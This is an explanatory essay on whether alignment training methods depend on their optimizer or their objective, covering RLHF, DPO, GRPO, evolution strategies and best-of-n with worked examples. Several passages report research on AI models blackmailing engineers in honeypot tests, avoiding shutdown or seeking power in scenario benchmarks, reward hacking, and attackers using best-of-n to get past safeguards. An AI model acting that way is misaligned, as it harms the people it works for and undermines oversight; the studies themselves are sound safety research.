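# Dependence on the optimizer and dependence on the training objective in alignment methods

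## Model, data, objective and optimizer

Alignment methods are procedures for making an AI system behave as its developers intend, for example by answering helpfully and declining dangerous requests. For today's language models, most of them are training methods. A training method combines an objective, which is a quantity that training is meant to raise or lower, such as a score for good answers, with an optimizer, which is a rule for changing the model in response to that quantity. People often discuss the two as one. Researchers have begun to keep the objective and replace the optimizer, which raises the question of how much of the method still works.

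*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares two optimizers on the same chatbot, Mistral-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters. Both runs used a reward model, a second network trained on preference judgements to score replies. One run used backpropagation, the standard technique, which calculates how each parameter affects the result. The other used random search, which randomly changed some of the chatbot's parameters, scored the replies of each altered copy with the reward model, and moved towards the changes that scored well. Random search reached the higher reward. On a separate set of safety and helpfulness prompts, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred each of the two tuned chatbots 12% of the time and called the rest ties.

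The reward model and the starting checkpoint stayed the same, but much else differed. The search adjusted only a few thousand numbers that summarise a small add-on to the network, while backpropagation adjusted the whole add-on. The two methods could also use very different numbers of scores. In an instruction-following experiment by the same team, the search used 1,764,000 and the gradient method used 122,880. Equal scores from one reward model also don't mean that the two chatbots behave alike. When Korotyshova and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model and another reward model, both methods raised the reward, but the entropy of the text (roughly, how unpredictable the word choices are) rose from 0.642 to 0.735 under the search and to 1.973 under backpropagation.

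Dependence on the optimizer matters mainly because developers may not always train models by backpropagation. Some critics of the current paradigm want to replace it with evolution, program synthesis (an automatic search for a computer program that fits the examples), or another learning rule. If one of these replaced gradient training, any alignment work that didn't carry over from gradient-trained models would have to be redone. Evolution already has working examples. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) tuned every weight of models with up to 14 billion parameters by random perturbation, using thirty perturbed copies at each step, and they present the result as an alternative to gradient-based reinforcement learning. Their method replaced only the last stage of training, after pretraining by backpropagation, so the experiment provides little evidence about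 a system that evolution built from the start.

### The parts of a training run

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives reply y to prompt x.

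The data are the examples used in training, such as documents, model answers, and pairs of replies labeled with the one a person preferred. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower, including any penalty terms. An objective to be lowered is usually called a loss. The optimizer is the rule that changes the parameters, or picks among candidate models, based on the objective.

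A toy example shows how the model, data, objective and optimizer fit together. Suppose a model multiplies its input by its only parameter, w. The data consist of one example, with input 3 and correct answer 6. The objective is to minimize the squared error, (3w − 6)². At w = 1 the error is 9 and its slope is −18, so raising w slightly lowers the error. An optimizer that subtracts 0.05 times the slope from w takes w to 1.9 and the error to 0.09.

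The gradient is the list of such slopes, one for each parameter. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute it exactly in a neural network. The computer runs the network forwards, keeps the intermediate results, and then applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. One backward pass computes every slope, even with billions of parameters. This takes extra memory, because the computer must hold the intermediate results and the gradient as well as the weights.

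One can also find the slope without calculus. In the toy case, the errors at w = 1.1 and w = 0.9 are 7.29 and 10.89, and dividing their difference by the 0.2 between the two values of w gives −18 again. Galatolo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models*, tune language models in this way. They evaluate the objective with random noise added to the weights and again with the same noise subtracted, then step in the better direction. This saves memory, but each pair of trials measures the slope along only one random direction. With many parameters, most directions have little to do with the task, and the usual complaint is that the method converges slowly.

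Backpropagation needs gradient access, meaning derivatives taken through the network, but some optimizers need only score access, meaning a number or a ranking for each candidate. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one. It changes the weights slightly and records one bit for whether the change made the preferred reply more likely and the rejected reply less likely. It then combines many of these bits into a direction for the update.

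### The usual pipeline

Developers normally train a chatbot in stages, and the objective changes less often than one might expect.

| Stage | Data | Objective | Usual optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Very large collections of text | Cross-entropy on the next token | Gradient descent, commonly the variant called Adam |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with good replies | Cross-entropy on those replies | The same |
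| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Prompts, the model's own replies, scores from a reward model | Expected reward minus a penalty for drift | A policy-gradient method such as PPO or GRPO |
| Direct preference optimization, an alternative to the row above | Pairs of replies, one preferred | A loss on the pairs | Gradient descent |

Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Supervised fine-tuning keeps this objective and this optimizer but changes the data, and that change turns a predictor of internet text into a model that answers questions.

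Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. Its loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred reply more than the probability of the rejected reply, with both measured relative to a frozen reference copy of the chatbot.

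Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes DPO as gradient ascent on the same objective as RLHF. Nearly everyone runs DPO with gradient ascent, but the loss doesn't require it. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) keeps the DPO loss unchanged and evaluates it at perturbed weights, using the same two-sided difference as in the toy case above.

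This separation also helps locate faults. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected replies, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Other replies then gain the lost probability. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply raised the likelihood of "Yes", and another in which DPO led a small model to comply with a request to help terrorists, which it had previously refused. The loss permits this outcome under any optimizer, but how often a given optimizer produces it is a question for experiment.

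### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning has a difficulty that the earlier stages do not. The model receives its reward after it finishes a reply, and a reply consists of discrete tokens. Because a token cannot be changed by a small amount, the reward has no gradient to propagate back through the text.

The policy gradient gets round this. For a given prompt x, the expected reward is the sum, over all possible replies, of each reply's probability times its reward:

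J = Σ π(y | x) × R(x, y)

Changing the parameters changes the probabilities. It does not change the reward of any particular reply. So the derivative falls on π alone, and the gradient of J is the sum of R(x, y) × ∇π(y | x), where ∇ stands for "gradient of". The ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm says that ∇π equals π × ∇log π. Substituting gives

∇J = Σ π(y | x) × R(x, y) × ∇log π(y | x)

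and a sum weighted by π is just an average over replies that the model itself writes. In words, the gradient of expected reward equals the expected value of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the reply. Nobody has to sum over all possible replies. It is enough to sample some, score them, and average.

Suppose a model can answer only A or B, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of A to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A earns a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. At θ = 0, each answer has probability one half, and the slope of its log-probability with respect to θ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Multiplying each answer's reward by its slope gives 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The average over sampled answers is 0.25, the same value as differentiating the expected reward directly.

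Those samples are noisy, since each is either 0.5 or 0. Practitioners first subtract the average reward, 0.5, from each score, which makes the sample 0.5 × 0.5 for A and −0.5 × −0.5 for B, or 0.25 in both cases. The difference between a reply's reward and the average is called the advantage. Lambert explains that the algorithms in use differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of each update.

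The optimizer in standard RLHF needs only the reward's numerical value, so the reward can be a black box, such as a reward model, a person pressing a button, or a program that checks a sum. The optimizer does need gradient access to the policy, because the policy-gradient formula contains the gradient of the policy's log-probability. Evolution strategies remove this requirement. In the method of Qiu and colleagues, the weights are "never differentiated, only evaluated". Their method also samples different sets of weights and has each generate its replies deterministically, whereas a policy-gradient run samples different replies from one set of weights.

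### PPO and GRPO

Early RLHF work built on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO collects a batch of replies, then takes a few gradient steps on that batch, tracking the ratio of each token's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. Once this ratio has moved in the desired direction beyond a set margin, the token stops contributing to the update. With a margin of 0.2, this happens to a token that PPO is making more likely once its probability has risen by more than 20%. PPO estimates advantages with an additional network, usually another large language model, that predicts the remaining reward at each token.

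Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, does not use a value network. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four replies is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct reply gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Every token in a reply receives the same advantage.

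Both names cover both an objective and an optimizer, which can confuse comparisons with other methods. PPO's clipped expression is a surrogate for expected reward, designed to keep gradient steps stable. Developers still want high expected reward, and an optimizer that works from scores can maximize it directly.

### KL divergence and the drift penalty

A reward model is an imperfect measure of quality, and a chatbot trained only to maximize its scores can drift into odd text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This movement is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over replies from the tuned model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's.

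Suppose the reference model refuses a borderline request half the time and complies half the time, while the tuned model refuses 90% of the time. The KL divergence, averaged over the tuned model's replies, is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the models were identical. KL divergence is not symmetric, so averaging over the reference model's replies instead gives a different value, about 0.51.

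The RLHF objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where the developer chooses β. Suppose refusing gets a reward of 1, complying gets 0, β is 0.5, and the reference model refuses half the time. At a refusal rate of 90%, the objective is about 0.72. At 99%, the expected reward is higher, but the penalty increases by more, so the objective falls to 0.67.

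Two methods can therefore use the same reward model but optimize different objectives. Standard GRPO includes the KL penalty, although Lambert notes that many training recipes for reasoning now switch it off. The search that Korotyshova and colleagues ran has no KL coefficient and does not use the reference model. Part of any difference between their two chatbots may come from the penalty rather than the optimizer.

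Lambert derives an exact formula for the policy that maximises the penalised objective. It multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by e^(R/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In the refusal example this gives a refusal rate of 88%. The formula depends only on the reward, the reference model and β, so any procedure that reached the maximum, whether by backpropagation or by random search, would end with the same probabilities on the prompts it trained on. Real runs stop short of the maximum, and the optimizer strongly affects where they stop.

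## Three ways a method can depend on its optimizer

People who ask whether an alignment method needs gradient descent may want to know whether the method makes sense without derivatives, whether it would be practical to run without them, or whether the evidence for its safety would still apply without them. The answers often differ, so each kind of dependence needs its own name.

A method depends on its optimizer *by definition* if stating it requires mentioning a derivative of the network. PPO depends on its optimizer in this way because each update is a step along a gradient, whereas RLHF's objective contains only scores and probabilities. Some methods use derivatives for a purpose other than training. For example, a developer might find and delete the documents that taught a model to give dangerous advice by checking which documents have gradients that point the same way as the gradient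 of a dangerous answer. This filter requires gradient access, although any optimizer could then train a new model on the remaining documents.

A method depends on its optimizer *in practice* if it can be stated without derivatives but would take too much computation to run without them. Random search could use the pretraining loss, for example, since the loss is only a number. Korotyshova and colleagues nonetheless present their search as a stage after supervised fine-tuning, not as a replacement for fine-tuning or pretraining. Dependence in practice can disappear as methods improve. According to Qiu and colleagues, earlier evolution strategies tested 10,000 or more altered copies at each step, on networks with a few million parameters at most. Few people expected the approach to work on billions of parameters, but thirty copies turned out to be enough at that scale.

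The last kind is dependence *of the evidence*, where every result showing that the method is safe comes from models trained with one optimizer. A method can have this problem and neither of the others. Suppose a company uses a reward model and PPO to train a chatbot to refuse requests for malware. All the training prompts are in English, and the company checks that the chatbot also refuses in French. An evolution strategy could reach the same reward with the same reward model and an acceptable amount of compute. But the reward never covered French, and the company ran the French test only on the PPO chatbot, so it doesn't know whether a chatbot trained with the evolution strategy would refuse in French.

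In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained some copies of a model with an evolution strategy and others with GRPO. Accuracy on the trained tasks was similar, but training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by a KL divergence of 0.62 under the evolution strategy and 0.01 under GRPO. A developer who had seen only the GRPO run might have concluded that training on mathematics doesn't affect chemistry answers.

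### The replacement test

To find out whether a method depends on its optimizer, a researcher can replace the update rule, hold everything else fixed, and compare the resulting models. Comparing their rewards shows only whether the new optimizer works, so the researcher also has to repeat the safety tests that justified the method.

Korotyshova and colleagues come close to this design. They ran GRPO and five derivative-free optimizers from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, and all six adjusted the same kind of summary numbers. But holding everything else fixed is difficult, and differences in at least six things can be mistaken for an effect of the optimizer.

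The starting model may already contain the behaviour that training seems to produce. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over Qwen-Math models, whose scores on a mathematics benchmark rose after training with random rewards. Some researchers suspect that these models had seen the benchmark during pretraining, in which case training may just have brought out memorised answers. The paper reports gains in other model families too, but another group found no consistent improvement. If two optimizers started from different checkpoints, a difference in memorised answers could look like a difference between the optimizers.

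To compare two optimizers, a researcher has to use the same reward function and generate the scored replies in the same way. Qiu and colleagues score replies from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, while GRPO scores sampled replies. Suppose the correct answer is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. Greedy decoding already earns the full reward of 1, but sampling earns 0.6 on average, so training on samples still favours raising that probability. The GRPO model would become more confident, and the researcher might wrongly attribute this to backpropagation.

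A model may stay close to its reference only because the objective includes a KL penalty. Hoy and colleagues set this penalty to zero in GRPO to match an evolution strategy that had none. This makes the comparison cleaner but removes part of the usual RLHF objective. A researcher could instead include the penalty in both runs, since estimating KL divergence requires only the probabilities that the trained model and its reference assign to a reply.

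The choice of trainable parameters can reverse the ranking of two methods. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, Korotyshova and colleagues' search scored 55.5% while adjusting about 4,000 numbers. GRPO, a gradient method, scored 48.3% when it adjusted a small add-on to the network and 69.2% when it adjusted every weight. The comparison isn't clean, because the run that adjusted every weight skipped supervised fine-tuning and so started from a different model.

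An optimizer may also do better because it scores more replies. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same team's search beat GRPO by 4.4 percentage points when it used 489,600 reward queries and GRPO used 184,320. In another comparison, with a smaller add-on and nearly equal numbers of queries, the lead was only 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. Other settings changed as well, so the extra queries may not explain the whole difference. Equal numbers of queries also don't mean equal compute, because GRPO runs backward passes too.

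Results also depend on when training stops. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, the evolution strategy scored 68.1% on chemistry after 100 iterations and 76.5% after 300, while GRPO scored 74.9%. When they used it to train one model on four tasks in turn, 300 iterations per task badly damaged performance on the earlier tasks, but 100 left performance about as stable as GRPO did. A researcher who tried only the longer run would have concluded that evolution strategies cause forgetting.

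Equal reward is a better stopping point for both runs than equal KL divergence from the starting model, although it is safer to compare the models at several points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides evidence for this. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimized against the proxies. It compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged, generates n replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. PPO moved much further in KL divergence for a similar gain in reward. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy reward.

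### What "gradient-free" can mean

Even a well-controlled comparison of gradient-based and gradient-free methods can leave the cause of a result unclear, because replacing GRPO with an evolution strategy changes at least four features of the update at once.

One is whether the gradient is exact or estimated. Backpropagation is exact, but PPO and GRPO apply it to a sample of replies, so they only estimate the gradient of expected reward. Evolution strategies estimate a gradient too. Let θ be the weights, R(θ) the reward they earn, ε a vector of independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ a small number. If R is smooth, then R(θ + σε) is roughly R(θ) plus σ times the slope along ε. Multiplying by ε and averaging over the noise gives

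average of R(θ + σε) × ε ≈ σ∇R(θ)

So the evolution strategy also moves along the gradient on average. When σ is larger or the reward has jumps, it follows the gradient of the reward averaged over nearby weights.

GRPO also differs from the evolution strategy in putting noise in the sampled tokens rather than in the weights. Qiu and colleagues suggest that token noise makes reward hacking more likely, since a model needs to sample, say, a meaningless symbol that scores well only once. They also say that their broader explanation still lacks direct evidence. If they are right about token noise, the benefit would come from putting noise in the weights, and a gradient method might get it too. Reinforcement learning researchers had already combined gradients with parameter noise.

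Optimizers also differ in whether they need gradients or only scores. Korotyshova and colleagues' search needs only scores, which let them tune a model with its weights stored in four bits each, a format too coarse for ordinary gradient training. The model lost only 1.1 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark. Their main optimizer uses only the ranking of the candidates, so it would make the same update whether the best candidate scored slightly or far above the rest.

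Finally, something has to keep the model from changing too much, which can be a penalty in the objective or a limit that comes from the update rule. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that when a model learns from its own fresh replies, each policy-gradient step can move it only a limited KL distance, even without a KL penalty. Gradient descent alone doesn't seem to limit changes to the weights in this way. In the models they examined, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged at their stored precision, while supervised fine-tuning, which also uses gradient descent, left at most 19% unchanged.

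The table applies the four distinctions to methods that have already come up.

| Method | Gradient of the objective | Source of noise | Access to the model | Restraint from the update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Estimated from sampled replies | Tokens | Gradient | Clipping, step size |
| DPO with backpropagation | Exact for each batch | Choice of batch | Gradient | Step size |
| DPO with two-sided differences | Estimated | Parameters, choice of batch | Score | Step size |
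| Evolution strategy with greedy decoding | Estimated, for an averaged reward | Parameters | Score | Step size, number of copies |
| Best-of-n | None | Tokens | Score | Number of replies |

### Dividing RLHF into objective and optimizer

RLHF is hard to classify in these terms because it restrains the model in several ways at once. The formula "expected reward minus β times KL divergence" is the easy part because it specifies which model would be best but not how to find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats PPO as one approximate optimizer for this objective.

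PPO's clipping belongs to the optimizer. The KL penalty compares the model with a fixed reference, but clipping compares it with the model that wrote the latest batch, so the reference for clipping moves during training. In the earlier refusal example, if clipping held each increase to exactly 20%, the refusal rate could go from 50% to 60%, 72% and 86% over three batches, and close to 100% on the fourth. The penalised objective's maximum stays at 88% however many batches the developer runs. Real clipping is looser than this, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that it doesn't by itself enforce a formal limit on KL divergence.

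A developer can, however, rewrite the restraint as part of an objective. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a forerunner of PPO, derives the limit on each update as a penalty and then uses a constraint instead, because the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, go further and put both restraints into one formula:

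expected advantage − β × [α × KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) × KL(π ‖ πₜ)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the fixed starting model, πₜ is the model at the start of the current update, and α, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between π₀ and πₜ. The formula seems to remove the distinction between objective and optimizer.

The distinction reappears once the updates converge. He and colleagues show that the best next model has probabilities proportional to π₀^α × πₜ^(1−α) × e^(A/β), where A is the advantage. With β at 1 and α at 0.5, the refusal rate in the example goes from 50% to 73%, 82% and 85%, and levels off at 88%. Optimizing with an ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.5 leads to the same final rate. As the model settles, the KL divergence between π and πₜ falls to zero, leaving only the penalty for diverging from π₀, with strength α × β. The comparison with πₜ therefore affects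 the intermediate models but not the final one.

The path the optimizer takes still matters, because real training runs stop before reaching the optimum. He et al. tested a version of PPO with both penalties and no clipping, and an AI judge preferred its answers to those of standard PPO 58.5% of the time.

Even β is hard to transfer from one optimizer to another. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026), which applies PPO to models that design molecules, explains that the KL coefficient in a PPO implementation doesn't correspond exactly to β in the formula. One reason is that PPO implementations often rescale the advantages. If the rewards in a batch have a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by it makes them ten times larger, so a separate KL term with the same coefficient has a tenth of its former relative weight. Copying the coefficient is therefore not enough to hold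 the KL penalty fixed in a replacement test.

Early stopping is harder to classify. Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the score level off sooner, much as early stopping would have, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds generally, a developer could remove the KL penalty from the objective and stop training early instead.

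*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the penalty and early stopping are not fully equivalent. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalised models earned more proxy reward at the same KL divergence, so they must have learned a different policy. Suppose, for example, that two kinds of dangerous request have the same rewards and the same reference probabilities, but the model learns to refuse one kind faster. The penalised objective is highest when the model refuses both kinds 88% of the time. Training without the penalty and stopping early might produce a model that refuses one kind 97% of the time and the other 70%.

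How easily a stopping rule transfers between optimizers depends on its wording. "Stop when the KL divergence reaches 5" refers to the model's outputs, so a developer can apply it with any optimizer, even if equal KL divergence is a poor basis for comparison. "Stop after 300 updates" has no fixed meaning across optimizers, because one optimizer's update may change the model far more than another's. A small learning rate has the same problem. Hoy and colleagues used 0.00075 for the evolution strategy and 0.00001 for GRPO, but the two numbers multiply different quantities, so neither setting would simply have carried over to the other run. It makes sense to count the learning rate as part of the optimizer, even though a developer may rely on it to keep the model close to its starting point.

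### Whether the division is good enough

Critics can object that objective and optimizer never separate cleanly, because the update rule affects the model in ways the objective doesn't specify. Chen, Li and colleagues study GRPO with rewards set by coin flips, so the objective contains no information about which answers are better. They find that clipping still lowers the entropy of the model's answers and so makes the model more confident, an effect that could not have been predicted from the reward.

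Evolution strategies raise a similar problem because they follow the reward averaged over nearby weights. Suppose one setting of the weights has a reward of 1 but every nearby setting has 0, while another setting and its neighbours all have 0.8. The optimizer will favour the second setting even though the first has a higher stated reward, so it has arguably changed the objective.

The post *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* makes the objection for gradient descent itself. In its examples, two runs with the same loss function but different initial weights settle at different points, one with a lower loss than the other. A third run, with a constant learning rate, circles the best point without reaching it. The post concludes that gradient descent has a "true objective", the size of the gradient, which differs from the developer's chosen loss. Its author conceded in the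 comments that this formula was wrong, but the examples don't depend on the formula. They show that a loss function alone doesn't determine the trained model. This is true even of linear regression, where many solutions may fit the data equally well and the optimizer determines which one the developer gets.

These are good reasons not to expect the objective to predict everything about a trained model. But the division is only meant to predict what will survive when someone replaces the optimizer. For that purpose, a workable rule is that a component belongs to the objective if another optimizer could use it unchanged, given only the candidate model and fixed references such as the data, the reward model and the starting checkpoint. By this rule, the KL penalty belongs to the objective, but clipping does not because it needs the model from the latest batch. The averaging in an evolution strategy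 doesn't either, because it depends on the noise that the strategy adds.

Many current recipes for reasoning models set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to zero, so only clipping, small steps and training on fresh replies keep the model near its starting point. Under the rule, a developer who keeps the reward from such a recipe but replaces GRPO loses that restraint, and has to test whether the new optimizer keeps the model close enough. If the recipe has a KL penalty, the new optimizer can use it too, but how closely the model follows the penalty on prompts outside the training set still depends on the training run.

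## Preference models and training data that any search can use

Under the same rule, finished reward models and training data count as part of the objective. A reward model can score replies however they were produced, and any learner that fits text can fit a document about a well-behaved AI. Methods built on either may depend on the optimizer more than this suggests, because developers make reward models by gradient descent, and the evidence for data-based methods comes from networks trained the same way.

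### From comparisons to scores

People often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to grade one reply. Preference learning therefore starts with a labeler who reads a prompt and two replies, A and B, and picks one. Labelers disagree, so a model of their choices has to predict the probability that a labeler picks A.

Bradley and Terry published the usual formula in 1952. It gives each reply a positive strength p and sets the probability that A beats B to p_A / (p_A + p_B). If each strength is e^r, where r is the reply's score, the probability becomes the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

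P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and A wins with a probability of about 0.73.

The training loss is again cross-entropy, now on the labeler's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. If three in four labelers choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln 3, or about 1.10, which makes the predicted probability of A 0.75. Lambert describes the usual network as a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of the last token into a score. DPO uses the same loss but derives the scores from the chatbot's own probabilities.

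Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give a probability of 0.73, so a score means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons outside its training set, by its calibration, and by the behaviour it leads to. When a calibrated model gives one response a 73% chance of winning a comparison, that response wins about 73% of the time.

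A preference model's scores have no fixed zero point because labelers compare replies to the same prompt. One prompt's replies might all score near 100 and another's near 0 without affecting the training loss. GRPO removes these differences in baseline between prompts by subtracting the mean score of the replies to each prompt. An evolution strategy can remove them by testing every altered copy of the model on the same prompts. If the copies answered different prompts, one could score highest merely because its prompts had high baselines.

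Some patterns of preference don't fit a single score. If labelers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce their choices. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, lists such cycles among the ways real preferences break the assumptions behind a single score. Preferences also drift during labeling, depend on how the question is framed, and mix several qualities. These are faults in the objective, so changing the optimizer doesn't remove them.

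The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari game players from people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to choose. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. To allow for careless answers, the team assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and caps the prediction at 0.95, however large the gap in scores.

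Christiano and colleagues wrote that any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm could optimize the learned reward. They chose policy gradients because the reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the robot trained, and policy gradients had worked well with changing rewards in earlier research.

### AI feedback and written principles

AI judges now make many of the comparisons that people used to make. Lambert reports that in most popular datasets for DPO and similar methods, a strong language model picks the winning reply. The judge's biases then enter the data. GPT-4, for example, tends to favour long replies and replies that resemble its own. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, used no judge. They took the preferred replies from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected replies from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so the label only records which model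 wrote the reply.

The mathematics stays the same when a model does the labeling. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model that reads images and text compares scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task. The reward model then learns from these labels using the Bradley-Terry formula or Plackett-Luce, its extension to ranked lists. Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the labeler picks the best item, then the best of the remainder, and so on.

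Developers can also write down the principles that an AI judge or editor should apply. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this for its chatbot, Claude, in a document called a constitution. The team wanted to reduce misconduct in "honeypots", invented scenarios where a model can reach its goal by, say, blackmailing an engineer. They generated transcripts of Claude in similar scenarios, used an AI judge to keep about 10,000 in which it behaved well, and fine-tuned a model on them. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the company's preference model (another name for a reward model) worked even worse. The team believes the preference model's scores were unreliable in such scenarios.

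Transcripts in which Claude explained its ethical reasoning worked much better, bringing the misconduct rate down to about 3%. For the most efficient dataset, which contained no honeypots, Claude wrote requests from users facing ethical dilemmas, drafted a reply to each, and rewrote the reply while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. Without the final rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

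A developer could use the judge, the preference model and the rewritten replies without computing gradients through the model being trained. But if the preference model gives bad scores in a situation that its comparisons never covered, an evolution strategy will receive the same bad scores as GRPO.

### Best-of-n sampling

Choosing transcripts by score is already a simple search. Best-of-n sampling applies it to every reply by generating n candidates and showing the user only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the chatbot's weights or require access to its probabilities, so a developer could run it on another company's model.

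In the earlier refusal example, with n = 4, the user sees a compliant reply only if all four replies comply, which happens one time in sixteen. The refusal rate therefore rises from 50% to 94%. However, the model must generate four replies for every answer, and the improvement ends if the scorer is removed. Best-of-n also can't select a reply that the model never writes. If only 1% of replies are acceptable, sixteen attempts include an acceptable one about 15% of the time.

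The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n comes from a short calculation. Rank each possible reply by the fraction of the chatbot's replies that score no higher. If ties are negligible, the rank u of a random reply is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks has density n × u^(n−1). The average logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old one is ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). For the highest of n ranks, the average of ln u is −1/n. Substituting gives

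KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is about 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural. The selected reply's average rank is n/(n + 1), so for n = 16 it beats a fresh reply about 94% of the time.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL formula is only an upper bound, though many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, have treated it as exact. The calculation treats ranks as continuous, but a language model samples from separate replies, some of which may be quite likely. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases.

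The error is small when every reply is unlikely. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely reply. If no reply has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is less than 0.0005, so the formula works well for long, free-form answers. The formula's value may be far too high for a chatbot that gives the same stock refusal half the time. A researcher who compares best-of-n with another optimizer on dangerous requests should therefore estimate the KL divergence instead of relying on the formula. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator based on the probability of the selected reply.

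The bound holds for any reward model, however bad, because it comes from the sampling procedure. A reply must also be among the n samples to be chosen, so best-of-n can multiply its probability by at most n. A dangerous reply that the chatbot gives 0.1% of the time could reach at most 1.6% with n = 16. That may still be too often, and attackers have used best-of-n to get past chatbots' safeguards. But an evolution strategy offers no comparable guarantee, even with the same reward model, because a change to the weights can alter the reply to any prompt by any amount.

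### Alignment through training data

Developers can also change the training data by adding demonstrations (such as the advice transcripts), removing harmful documents before pretraining, or writing new documents about AI systems that behave well. None of these methods is defined in terms of the optimizer.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has read about AI. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. One version had ordinary data. For another, they used a blocklist to replace text about AI, which affected about 9% of the pretraining data. For each of the other two, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, with the systems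 choosing the right action in one version's documents and the wrong action in the other's.

The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for goals such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They had written the synthetic documents around 2,671 of these scenarios, which came from articles and similar sources. They left out the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks, to test whether the effect would generalise.

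| Training data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

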